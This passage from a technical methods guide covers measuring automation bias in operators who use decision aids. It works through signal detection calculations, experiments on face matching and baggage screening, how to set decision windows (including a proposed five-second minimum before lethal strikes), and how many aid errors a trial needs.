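If prevalence is 50 percent, costs are equal and the aid is right on 90 percent of each class, p is 0.9 after a "hostile" label. An operator with an unaided d′ of 1.5 should set the cutoff at ln(0.1/0.9) ÷ 1.5, or −1.46. They will accept 98.66 percent of the right "hostile" labels and 76.26 percent of the wrong ones. Because nine labels in ten are right, overall acceptance is 0.9 × 98.66 + 0.1 × 76.26, or 96.4 percent. The operator decides correctly in 0.9 × 98.66 + 0.1 × 23.74, or 91.2 percent, of cases. The figures for "not hostile" labels are the same because the case is symmetrical.

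Now suppose a shorter decision window cuts the operator's d′ to 0.8. The table compares the best operator with one whose cutoffs stay at −0.5 and +0.5 in both windows.

| | Best operator, d′ 1.5 | Best operator, d′ 0.8 | Cutoffs ±0.5, d′ 1.5 | Cutoffs ±0.5, d′ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs | ±1.46 | ±2.75 | ±0.50 | ±0.50 |
| Acceptance | 96.4% | 99.8% | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accepted errors per aid error | 76.3% | 99.1% | 40.1% | 54.0% |
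| Correct classifications rejected | 1.3% | 0.1% | 10.6% | 18.4% |
| Final decisions correct | 91.2% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 78.0% |

The best operator accepts three-quarters of the aid's errors in the longer window and nearly all of them in the shorter one, but any operator with the same d′ and a different policy would make more mistakes. The operator with fixed cutoffs catches many more of the aid's errors, but would have made fewer mistakes in both windows by accepting every label.

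These calculations quantify how much acceptance an aid's accuracy justifies, which is part of the definition of automation bias. An operator shows the bias if they accept more of the aid's errors than the best operator with the same unaided d′ would. A rise in acceptance when time is short isn't enough to show bias, because the best operator's acceptance rises too.

The table also shows that the best operator adds little to this aid, 1.2 percentage points in the longer window and almost nothing in the shorter one. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) similarly concludes, from a simple probability analysis, that people who can't tell when an aid is likely to be wrong do worse by weighing its advice case by case than by routinely accepting or routinely ignoring it.

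An operator who keeps the same cutoffs when d′ falls is giving the label less weight. With a lower d′, each unit of the operator's own evidence is less informative, so the label should move the cutoff further. To account for this, the experimenter can multiply the distance between the cutoffs by d′. The ideal value of this product depends only on the aid, and here it is 2 × ln 9, or 4.39, in both windows. For the operator with fixed cutoffs, the product is 1.5 in the longer window and 0.8 in the shorter one, so the weight they give the label falls from 34 to 18 percent of the ideal. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, use this ratio of actual to ideal weight to measure how far an operator trusts an aid.

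### Rare targets and unequal costs

Few real consoles have a prevalence of 50 percent. In the example of 1,000 contacts with 100 hostile ones, half of the "hostile" labels were wrong. After such a label p is 0.5, so the best cutoff is 0 and the operator should decide as if there were no label. With a d′ of 1.5, the best operator accepts exactly half of the "hostile" labels. Only 10 of the 820 contacts labelled "not hostile" are attackers, so the best cutoff after that label is 2.93 and the operator accepts practically all of these labels. The team makes 94.9 percent of its decisions correctly, against 90 percent for the aid alone. The same operator improves on the aid by four times as much here as in the balanced case, because 90 of the aid's 100 errors are among its 180 "hostile" labels.

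If the two kinds of error have different costs, the formula becomes

c* = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′,

where each cost is the loss compared with a correct answer on the same contact. Suppose that a miss is five times as costly as a false alarm, and return to a prevalence of 50 percent and a d′ of 1.5. The best cutoffs move to −2.54 after "hostile" and +0.39 after "not hostile". The distance between them is unchanged, but the operator now accepts 99.6 percent of "hostile" labels and only 82.2 percent of "not hostile" ones.

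This operator is right on 87.7 percent of contacts, compared with the aid's 90 percent. But per 1,000 contacts, misses fall from 50 to 18 while false alarms rise from 50 to 105. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 5, the weighted total of errors falls from 300 to about 196. The experimenter therefore has to set these weights before the trial and tell the operators what they are. Otherwise an operator who sensibly accepts more false alarms to avoid misses will look like one who distrusts the aid.

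Meyer and Kuchar give a useful case for checking a spreadsheet. The operator and the aid both have a d′ of 1, the aid's own cutoff is −0.3, the two classes are equally common and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The operator's best cutoff is −0.693 without an aid, −1.321 after an alert and 0.313 when the aid gives no alert.

They also calculated the best performance an operator and an aid can achieve together. If the aid displays the strength of its evidence and the operator combines it perfectly with their own, the team's d′ is √(d′₁² + d′₂²), where d′₁ and d′₂ are the sensitivities of the operator and the aid. In the balanced example, this would raise the best operator's accuracy from 91.2 to 93.1 percent. The limit is lower if the aid shows only a label, because a label carries less information. An operator and an aid that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 with a label, compared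 with 1.41 if the aid shares its evidence. When the aid has a d′ of 2 and the operator a d′ of 1, the limit with a label is only 2.06. An operator much less sensitive than the aid can therefore improve the team's performance only slightly, but can reduce it considerably by overriding the aid too often.

### How far people fall short

Real operators usually move their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), Bartlett and McCarley measured the gap in three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 participants recruited from an Australian university. Participants judged whether an image of random dots, split 52 to 48 between the two colours, was mostly orange or mostly blue. They made 100 judgments alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. The experimenters told them how accurate the aid was, let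 them take as long as they liked and gave them feedback after every trial.

The aid raised d′ by an average of 0.54 across the three experiments. Bartlett and McCarley then used each participant's unaided d′ to predict the team's d′ under seven models of joint decision-making. The last column below shows how far each prediction was above or below the teams' actual d′.

| Model | How the team decides | Predicted minus observed d′ |
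|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Combines the evidence of operator and aid, with more weight on the more sensitive party | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Combines the evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | The operator moves the cutoff by the ideal amount after each label | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "no" only if operator and aid both do | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Whoever has the higher d′ makes every decision | +0.29 |
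| Probability matching | In a disagreement, follows the aid 93 percent of the time | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | −0.27 |

The aid was usually more sensitive than the participant, so the "best decides" row means that the average participant would have done better by accepting every label. Participants were right on about 90 percent of aided trials, while the aid was right on 93 percent. Bartlett and McCarley estimated the participants' average cutoffs at −0.54 and +0.60, when the best values were −1.19 and +1.19, so the label moved the cutoffs about half as far as it should have. Participants can't have been short of time or unaware of the aid's accuracy, so neither explains the shortfall.

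In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was, but participants did no better with it. A points system for correct answers made no clear difference either. In a doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) went on to try confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and performance remained highly inefficient in every format. Designers who hope to solve the problem by showing a confidence figure beside the label should test it first.

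(Anyone who copies formulas from the archived manuscript of the 2017 paper should correct three misprints. The formula for c needs the sum of the z scores, optimal weighting needs the squares of the two sensitivities, and in the team's false-alarm rate the weight on the operator's rate after a "no" is one minus the aid's false-alarm rate.)

A more realistic task produced worse results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage, again with an aid that was 93 percent reliable. Their performance came closest to the coin-flip model. This changed little with the timing of the label, how certain participants could be of what the target looked like, or how often a knife was present.

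The gap between actual and best possible use grows as aids become more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were 60, 85 and 96 percent reliable. Only the 85 and 96 percent aids improved participants' discrimination, yet participants came closest to the best possible use with the 60 percent aid. That aid performs close to chance and should get very little weight, so people who underweight every aid will use it about right, even without skill.

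Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty with 127 participants tested in 2023. Performance with the aid was below ideal in every condition. The shortfall was largest with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task, and the loss of accuracy was substantial. Participants did not rely on the aid more when it was more reliable or when their own judgment was less useful. If time pressure makes a task harder in the same way, operators will lose more of a good aid's benefit when they have less time to decide. This prediction needs to be tested in experiments that vary the time limit.

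"Efficiency" in this line of research means closeness to the best possible d′, but *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* uses a ratio of performance with and without the aid. On that measure, valid cues left efficiency unchanged, although the aid still helped with difficult tasks. This doesn't contradict the results based on d′, because the two measures define efficiency differently.

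### What else can look like a shifted cutoff

Unequal variances are a known problem in baggage screening. Some prohibited items are obvious and others are nearly invisible, so the evidence varies more for bags with a threat than for harmless bags. The ordinary formula for d′ then gives different values for the same ability, depending on the cutoff. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, demonstrated this with 31 professional screeners. When instructions led the screeners to call more bags suspicious, their d′ fell, even though an alternative measure that allows for unequal variances stayed constant. The alternative is

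dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)],

where s is the standard deviation for harmless cases divided by the standard deviation for targets. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, Sterchi and colleagues estimated s at 0.5.

When the signal and noise distributions have unequal variances, a shift in an operator's cutoff can look like carelessness in aided trials. For example, a screener might have hit and false-alarm rates of 84.1 and 30.9 percent after an alarm, and 69.1 and 6.7 percent without one. The ordinary d′ is then 1.5 after an alarm and 2.0 without one, which suggests that the screener inspects flagged bags less thoroughly. But if the noise distribution has half the standard deviation of the signal distribution (s = 0.5), dₐ, which accounts for this difference, is 1.58 in both cases, so only the cutoff has moved.

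Sterchi and colleagues recommend that X-ray inspection studies always report dₐ, with s set to 0.5, alongside d′. For other tasks, the experimenter can estimate s by asking operators to rate their confidence after each decision. Treating each confidence level as a separate cutoff gives several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates instead of one. The best-cutoff formula also assumes equal variances, so that assumption needs to be checked there too.

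Correlated errors are more serious, because they can produce a difference between the cutoffs even when the aid has had no influence. For example, a harmless aircraft on a steep descent may look hostile to both the aid and the operator. Consider an operator who sees no labels. This operator calls 80 percent of hostile contacts hostile when the aid would have classified them correctly, and 50 percent when it would have been wrong. The operator also calls harmless contacts hostile 20 percent of the time when the aid would have been right, and 50 percent when it would have been wrong. If the analyst sorts these unaided answers by the hidden labels, the cutoff is −0.42 for contacts labelled hostile and +0.42 for contacts labelled harmless. The analyst could mistake this difference of 0.84 for the aid's influence.

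This kind of overlap seems to be common. *Beyond AI advice* reanalyses more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, in medicine, misinformation detection and other fields. It simulates asking another unaided person to settle disagreements between one unaided person and an AI system. The second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of the cases where it was right, but rejected it in only 47 percent of the cases where it was wrong. People often made the same mistakes as the AI without having seen its answer.

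The best safeguard is to have operators judge the same contacts, or equally difficult ones, without labels, and to sort their answers by the labels the aid would have given. The distance between the resulting cutoffs is a baseline to compare with the aided distance. Meyer and Kuchar point out that correlated errors also lower the best possible team performance. The best-operator figures above are therefore upper limits.

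A label can influence an operator's answers without moving the operator's cutoff. For example, an operator with a d′ of 1.5 and no bias might judge each contact while ignoring the aid's label, then flip a coin whenever that judgement and the label disagree. After a "hostile" label, this operator answers "hostile" to 88.7 percent of hostile contacts and 61.3 percent of harmless ones. The formulas give a cutoff of −0.75, although the operator's cutoff never moved, and a d′ of 0.92, well below the true 1.5. If the measured d′ drops after both labels, the operator may be deferring on some trials or looking less carefully when the aid is present.

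Bartlett and McCarley could not tell which process their participants used. A model in which people moved their cutoffs too little fitted the data about as well as one in which they sometimes simply deferred to the automation. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the cutoff model, partly because the deference model fitted best only if participants' rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, later varied the difficulty of the task in two experiments. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people moved their cutoffs on some trials and deferred outright on others.

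The difference matters for safety because an operator who moves a cutoff will still override the aid when the contrary evidence is strong, while one who defers at random will accept some obvious errors. An experimenter can distinguish the two by including aid errors that range from subtle to obvious and checking whether overrides increase with the strength of the evidence against the aid.

Signal detection measures also do not account for how long a decision took. In an air traffic control task, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023, *Automated decision aids*) found that people responded more slowly when they correctly rejected wrong advice than on matched trials without an aid. A short decision window could therefore cut off some correct overrides. The d′ from an unaided block would then overstate how well the operator can judge a contact against a contrary label, even if the aided and unaided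 blocks used the same window.

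## Setting the decision window

The length of the decision window affects every measure described so far. If operators finish long before it closes, the trial does not test time pressure. If they have no time to use the evidence, they can catch the aid's errors only by luck. The experimenter also has to decide what the limit restricts, because the usual ways of creating time pressure affect different parts of the operator's work.

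### Ways to create time pressure

One method is to remove the image after a fixed exposure, which limits how much evidence operators can gather but not how long they can think. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a 1988 experiment in which radiologists saw each X-ray image for a quarter of a second. They detected 70 percent of obvious cancers and 30 percent of subtle ones, compared with 98 and 74 percent when they had unlimited time. Fixed exposure suits jobs in which the evidence disappears, but it is a poor model of the invented air-defence console, where the track stays on the screen until the operator answers.

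A response deadline covers looking, thinking and pressing the key. Lee, Vast and Butavicius used one in a 2006 face-matching experiment, in which participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants had 6 or 15 seconds, and a moving bar showed the time left. The shorter deadline made a difference only when they also had to check details such as a person's age, height or address.

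Those extra checks are a second task, which takes up the operator's attention without changing the time allowed. The joystick task in Skitka's experiment did the same. A second task is realistic for operators who also have to answer a radio, but operators can choose how to divide their effort, so the experimenter has to score both tasks. Otherwise, an operator who neglects the radio will seem unaffected by pressure.

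Experimenters can also speed up the flow of cases. This limits only the average time per case, so operators can spend longer on difficult cases and catch up on easy ones, as passport officers do when a queue builds up. This method suits such jobs better, while a deadline for each case suits the console, because the operator must decide about each contact by a particular time. If contacts arrive in groups, console experiments need both methods.

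### Choosing the lengths

The first candidate for the decision window comes from the operational timeline. Suppose the radar detects a contact 60 seconds before the last useful moment to intercept it. The aid needs 15 seconds of tracking before it can show a label, and launching takes 15 seconds after the decision. That leaves the operator 30 seconds to decide, or 10 seconds per contact if three arrive together.

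Service targets also need to be converted into time per decision. In 2016, British border officials had to process 95 percent of passengers from the European Economic Area within 25 minutes of arrival. If 300 passengers arrived at once and six desks were open, each passenger would get 30 seconds, including time to hand over the passport and answer questions. Comparing faces might take only a few of those seconds.

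The experimenter then needs to know how people perform without the aid at several window lengths around that figure. A self-paced pilot helps to set the range. In Lu and colleagues' pilot, seven people watched animated traffic and pressed a key once they would feel safe taking over the car. The shortest time was 3 seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough. The main experiment extended this range in both directions, using videos of 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 and 20 seconds.

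The experimenter uses the unaided results to pick a window in which sensitivity (d′) has clearly fallen but is still well above zero, plus a longer window for comparison. How far above zero d′ should be depends on the aid. In the earlier example with an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, the best operator with a d′ of 0.8 accepts 99.1 percent of the aid's errors. Even an operator who accepted every label would exceed that benchmark by less than one percentage point, so a trial with this window could not show automation bias. With a d′ of 1.5, the best operator accepts 76.3 percent of the errors, so a trial could detect excessive acceptance.

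Sometimes the operational timeline allows so little time that unaided operators perform close to chance. The trial should still include that window, because near-chance performance means that operators cannot act as a check on the aid. Testing a longer window as well can then show how much time they would need to do so.

### Face matching at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 seconds

Two studies of unaided face matching are good models for this pilot work. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) tested 40 students on 200 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. Below the faces, a row of figures represented the remaining queue, and a needle moved between green and red zones to show whether the student was keeping up. The average time allowed per pair changed after every 40 pairs, falling from 10 seconds to 8, 6, 4 and 2 for half the students and rising from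 2 to 10 for the other half.

Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, made the task harder by using student identity photographs taken at least three months before the comparison picture and by making mismatches rare, at 15 or 16 of the 200 pairs. Their first experiment had 80 students and the same five targets, and their second had 60 students and left out the 10-second target. In both experiments, the targets shrank for some students and grew for others, and Fysh and Bindemann combined the two orders when comparing targets.

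In the table below, a cutoff (c) below zero means participants leaned towards answering "same person", and "near 0" means the cutoff did not differ significantly from zero. If a cell does not mention d′, d′ did not drop significantly.

| Target | 2016, shrinking targets | 2016, growing targets | 2017, first experiment | 2017, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | c near 0 | c below 0 | c near 0 | Not used |
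| 8 s | c near 0 | c near 0 | c below 0 | c near 0 |
| 6 s | c near 0 | c near 0 | c below 0 | c near 0 |
| 4 s | d′ lower than at 8 s; c near 0 | c near 0 | d′ lower than at 10 s; c below 0 | d′ lower than at 6 s; c below 0 |
| 2 s | d′ lower than at 8 s; c below 0 | d′ lower than at 4 s and 10 s; c near 0 | d′ lower than at 10 s; c below 0 | c below 0 |

The two 2016 columns show why the order of the time targets matters. Students leaned towards "same person" at 2 seconds when the targets shrank, and at 10 seconds when they grew. Both were the last block, so the lean came from time spent on the task. An experimenter who had used only one order would have drawn a false conclusion about time pressure.

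Sensitivity, by contrast, was lower at 2 seconds whether that target came first or last. In the group with growing targets, students recognised an average of 81 percent of matches and 86 percent of mismatches at 2 seconds, giving a d′ of 1.96 and a cutoff of +0.10. At 10 seconds, the averages were 95 and 86 percent, giving a d′ of 2.73 and a cutoff of −0.28. The change in d′ is mostly due to the target, and the change in cutoff mostly to the order.

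The 2017 data again show the two effects separately. Between the first and last blocks of the first experiment, accuracy rose from 66 to 81 percent on matches and fell from 74 to 53 percent on mismatches. Over the same blocks, d′ fell only slightly, from 1.06 to 0.95, but the cutoff moved from +0.12 to −0.40. This shift may partly be due to participants learning that mismatches were rare, although the same shift appeared in 2016, when half the pairs were mismatches.

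Fysh and Bindemann suggest that performance starts to deteriorate at about 4 seconds. That estimate is plausible for these photographs but imprecise. Each participant saw only three or four mismatches at each target, so individual values of d′ were very rough. In the second experiment, d′ was significantly lower than at 6 seconds when the target was 4 seconds but not when it was 2, which is hard to explain unless chance played a large part.

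Even 2 seconds was too long for a strong test with the easier photographs. In a second experiment in 2016, three groups of 20 students each kept a single target throughout. Accuracy was 85 percent at both 4 and 2 seconds, and 75 percent at 1 second. That set of faces would therefore suit a window of about 1 second, while the identity photographs would need closer to 4. Because the suitable window depends on the material, the experimenter has to repeat the pilot whenever the material changes.

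### Blocked or mixed windows

In a blocked design, the window stays the same for many trials, so operators can settle into a pace. This is realistic for a job with quiet and busy periods, but the effect of time on task can be mistaken for an effect of the window. Running half the participants in reverse order helps only partly, because with five windows in order of length, the middle one always comes third and the longest and shortest always come first or last. It is better to rotate the order so that every window appears equally often in every position, or to give each group a single window and recruit more people.

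A mixed design changes the window from trial to trial, which spreads the effects of fatigue and practice evenly across window lengths. However, operators who do not know how long they have may hurry on every trial or run out of time on the short ones. Showing the length before each trial solves this problem, but operators may still carry the pace of one trial into the next. Lu and colleagues, who mixed their video lengths at random, also cautioned that people might look at a scene differently if they knew the length beforehand.

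Rotated blocks are the better choice for most consoles because real operators usually know roughly how busy they are. Mixed windows with a warning suit jobs where an urgent case can interrupt routine ones.

### What the window covers

If the aid's label appears with the case, a single window can run from that moment to the final decision. This arrangement matches the console most closely. As in any advice-first design, the experimenter also needs a separate unaided block with the same window.

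If operators answer before they see the label, the experimenter has to decide which of the two answers to limit:

- A limit on the first answer alone reduces the evidence the operator has gathered, but leaves unlimited time to consider the label.
- A limit on the final answer alone puts pressure on the response to the label, but lets the operator study the case thoroughly beforehand.
- A single limit on both makes the operator divide the time. Someone who takes seven of ten seconds over the first answer has only three left to reconsider it.

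Separate time limits for the two answers are easiest to interpret, if the report gives both. For example, operators might have eight seconds to judge a contact, then four more to accept or reject the label. The experimenter should not describe this as a twelve-second decision, because an operator who saw the label from the start could spend all twelve seconds looking for evidence against it.

If the real aid needs time to process a case, the trial should show the label after the same delay. A label that appears six seconds into a ten-second window leaves the operator four seconds to check it, while one that appears immediately can influence where the operator looks first.

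A visible countdown lets operators plan and reduces accidental timeouts, but they have to look away from the evidence to read it. If the real console has one, the trial should too. Otherwise, operators can learn the length of the window in practice trials, and the experimenter doesn't need to add a countdown to the screen.

### Timeouts and defaults

Some windows will close before the operator answers, and leaving those trials out can distort the results. Strickland and colleagues found that correct overrides tend to be slow, so the unanswered trials may include many correct overrides that the operator did not finish in time.

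Suppose an operator sees 100 wrong "hostile" labels, accepts 60, overrides 28 and runs out of time on 12. The rate of accepted errors depends on how the experimenter counts the timeouts.

| Treatment of the 12 timeouts | Accepted errors per aid error |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60/88 = 68% |
| The system holds fire | 60/100 = 60% |
| The system follows the label | 72/100 = 72% |

The main acceptance figure should score each timeout by what the real system does when nobody answers, with the number of timeouts printed beside it. If the system holds fire when nobody answers, a timeout after a "hostile" label has the same result as an override, while one after "not hostile" has the same result as an acceptance. The experimenter therefore needs to count timeouts separately for each label. It also helps to record the keys operators press just after the window closes, because these show which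 answer they were about to give.

What the system does if the operator does not respond can matter more than the length of the window. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes two modes of the Patriot air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the operator authorises it, and in automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. An operator who freezes therefore spares a misidentified aircraft in semi-automatic mode but lets the system destroy it in automatic mode.

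Operators also have to know which default applies. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait in 2003, crews began keeping their launchers on standby so commanders could check again before firing. When the system later reported a missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. A trial should therefore include practice with the default and a question afterwards to check that participants understood it.

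### Checking that operators felt the pressure

A decision window that seems short may not restrict participants. In the 2016 face-matching study, they took less than 2.5 seconds on average even when they had 10. In the first experiment, they were behind schedule on only 0.54 percent of trials. Bindemann and colleagues suggest that the faces may have been too easy, or that students had little reason to prolong the session. The 1-second target did restrict participants, who were behind schedule on about a quarter of trials. Six of the 20 failed to meet the target over the whole experiment.

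The best way to check whether a decision window limits operators is to compare whole distributions of response times, since an average can hide the slow answers that a deadline cuts off. If operators with a 20-second window answer 95 percent of cases within 4 seconds, a 5-second window will hardly limit them. The experimenter should also plot acceptances and overrides separately. If many overrides come in the last second, the window is probably preventing other overrides.

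Time pressure can affect people who still have time left, and response times alone may not reveal this. When the time targets shrank during the 2016 study, participants averaged under 2 seconds per pair at the 8-, 4- and 2-second targets, but their d′ was lower at 4 and 2 seconds than at 8. The moving needle may have made them feel rushed, but the lower d′ could also be due to how long they had been working by then.

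To help measure that feeling, Lu and colleagues asked participants after each video to rate from 0 to 100 whether they had had enough time. The ratings rose with almost every increase in the time allowed, even from 12 to 20 seconds, so people clearly noticed the differences. But participants who felt short of time did not perform reliably worse than the others. Such a rating, or the time-pressure scale in NASA's Task Load Index (a standard workload questionnaire), can confirm that operators felt the pressure, though only the unaided d′ shows whether it affected their judgment.

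### The proposal for a five-second minimum

In 2026 Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at a US advocacy group, proposed requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation of a lethal attack and the attack itself. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the rule would cover decisions about people and about platforms such as ships and aircraft. It would exempt systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells, and commanders could waive it. Viteznik calls five seconds a floor and expects longer delays where civilians are present or the target is ambiguous.

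The article puts the lower bound at about three seconds because drivers resuming control of an automated car cannot build even minimal awareness of the traffic in less time. It reports useful gains up to about seven seconds. It names no studies, but the figures resemble those of Lu and colleagues, whose 34 participants watched traffic videos and then placed the cars on a map. Errors in the number and position of cars levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds, but estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

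These results only weakly support a five-second window. The experiment had no video between 3 and 7 seconds long. The times cover only the fixed viewing period, not the map task, which participants could do at their own pace. Participants were also watching attentively and knew what they would have to report. Lu and colleagues warn that real drivers may need longer, and conclude that no single lead time suits every traffic situation. Participants were slowest to judge speed, which, along with heading, may be the evidence a radar operator needs to tell an attacker from an airliner.

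Other driving research mostly supports longer times. In a 2020 follow-up article, Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about 7 seconds to regain awareness. The simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds with uninterrupted manual driving. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had been driving throughout. In another simulator study, drivers were considerably safer with 5 seconds than with 2, which is the best evidence in this literature for the proposal. According to EE World, drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency.

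An operator already watching a screen also has a different task from a driver who looks up from a tablet. The operator may need less time to get oriented, but has to find a reason to doubt a specific label. The face-matching studies are closer to that task, and they suggest the time required depends heavily on the evidence. Five seconds would be ample for two clear photographs but might be only just enough for an older identity picture. These results don't show how long it takes to check a radar track or a fused intelligence report.

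The upper bound has less support. The article refers to research in which ten-second delays in position updates made combat identification worse. This matches *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), in which participants played a soldier at a checkpoint and could consult a map of friendly troops. When the map was ten seconds out of date, participants shot more friendly soldiers, even if they had been warned about the delay. Their hit rate and d′ did not change significantly, but they became more willing to shoot.

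The data in that experiment were ten seconds old, but participants could fire without waiting. An operator who waits while a live display keeps updating would gain information. Bryant and Smith tested no other delay and called the ten-second figure "somewhat arbitrary", so the result does not show when waiting becomes harmful. It does suggest that the label and the track data should keep updating during any mandatory pause.

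Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites the shooting down of the Tornado, and puts the time between detection and impact at less than ten seconds. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they used even six seconds of that minute, a five-second minimum would have changed nothing. The inquiry does support delay for a different reason. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A pause can therefore prevent an error without improving human judgment, if it is long enough for the evidence to change.

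The proposal also doesn't ensure that operators use the five seconds to review a recommendation. An operator can approve it after one second and wait out the other four, much as the students left most of their ten seconds unused. If ten recommendations arrive together, all ten attacks could go ahead after five seconds, leaving an average of half a second to review each. To protect human review, a rule would need to set a minimum review period for each target and prevent those periods from overlapping.

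Five seconds is a reasonable minimum delay to try first, but the evidence does not favor it over other delays as a legal threshold. A trial would have operators judge the same cases with no minimum delay and with delays of, say, 5, 10 and 20 seconds, on a display that keeps updating. A delay improves their review if it leads them to override more wrong labels without also overriding more correct ones.

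## Planting aid errors and sizing the trial

Only cases that the aid gets wrong show whether operators catch its errors, and a good aid is seldom wrong. The length of a trial therefore depends mainly on how many aid errors the experimenter needs.

### How many errors are enough

Suppose a test agency wants to show that an operator accepts fewer than 10 percent of the aid's errors. If the true rate were 10 percent, the operator would override all n errors with probability 0.9ⁿ. That probability first drops below 5 percent at 29 errors (0.9²⁹ = 0.047), so 29 errors with none accepted are enough for 95 percent confidence. An aid that is 95 percent accurate makes 29 errors in about 580 cases, which take 97 minutes at ten seconds each. An aid that is 99 percent accurate makes 29 errors in about 2,900 cases, which take eight hours, and by then fatigue would also affect the answers.

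A good operator can easily fail this test by accepting a single error. The agency can allow one or two mistakes, but it must then plant more errors and set the number in advance.

| Accepted errors allowed | Errors needed | Cases, 95% accurate aid | Cases, 99% accurate aid | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 580 | 2,900 | 23% | 56% |
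| 1 | 46 | 920 | 4,600 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 1,220 | 6,100 | 41% | 88% |

An experimenter can learn almost nothing about an individual operator from very few aid errors. With two errors per decision window, as in one face-matching experiment, an operator who overrides both could still have a true acceptance rate of up to 78 percent. Estimating a rate well above 10 percent also takes many errors. If operators accept about 40 percent of errors, the experimenter needs roughly 92 independent errors to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points.

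### Making the aid worse

The quickest way to get more errors is to lower the aid's accuracy. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) gave students nine seconds to search each image of subway baggage, with an aid that was 70, 80 or 90 percent accurate. The simplest version of the aid was set to make 30, 20 or 10 errors per 100 images.

Participants knew how accurate their aid was. In interviews, those with the 70 percent aid said they expected frequent errors and felt compelled to check every "safe" image carefully, while those with the 90 percent aid were willing to follow its advice. Each group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, but one would expect sensible people to respond this way.

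Even an ideal operator would accept a smaller share of errors from a worse aid. If both classes are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, an ideal operator with an unaided d′ of 1.5 accepts 89 percent of the errors made by a 95 percent accurate aid, but only 43 percent of those made by a 70 percent accurate one. An agency that degraded the aid to save time could therefore halve the share of errors accepted without learning anything about how operators would treat the real aid. If it has no alternative, it should test some operators at the real error rate to measure how much the change affects acceptance.

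### Pooling operators

Twenty operators who each see ten errors provide 200 observations, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If N is the total number of observations, m the number per operator and ρ the correlation between two answers from the same operator, then

effective number of observations = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.2, the 200 observations provide as much information as about 71 independent ones (200 ÷ 2.8). Doubling the errors per operator to 20 raises this only to 83, while doubling the number of operators raises it to 143. Recruiting more operators is usually better than planting more errors per operator, though each new operator also has to be trained.

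Responses to the same case can be correlated too. If all 20 operators see the same ten errors, two or three unusually easy ones will raise everyone's detection rate. It is better to draw each operator's errors from a larger pool and to use a statistical model that allows for differences among operators and among cases.

Pooling also hides differences between operators. If 19 operators accept none of their ten planted errors and one accepts all ten, the pooled rate is 5 percent, which understates the risk when that one operator is on duty. The report should therefore give each operator's count as well as the average.

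Exclusions need care for the same reason. Zhou dropped a participant who was less accurate than the aid, judging that he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But someone who overrides a good aid too often will also score below it, and a trial of acceptance has to include such people.

### Planting errors in routine work

Airports avoid long test sessions by testing screeners while they work. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals that the threat was artificial and removes it, and the screener inspects the bag again. The test therefore does not hold up a harmless passenger or let a real threat through.

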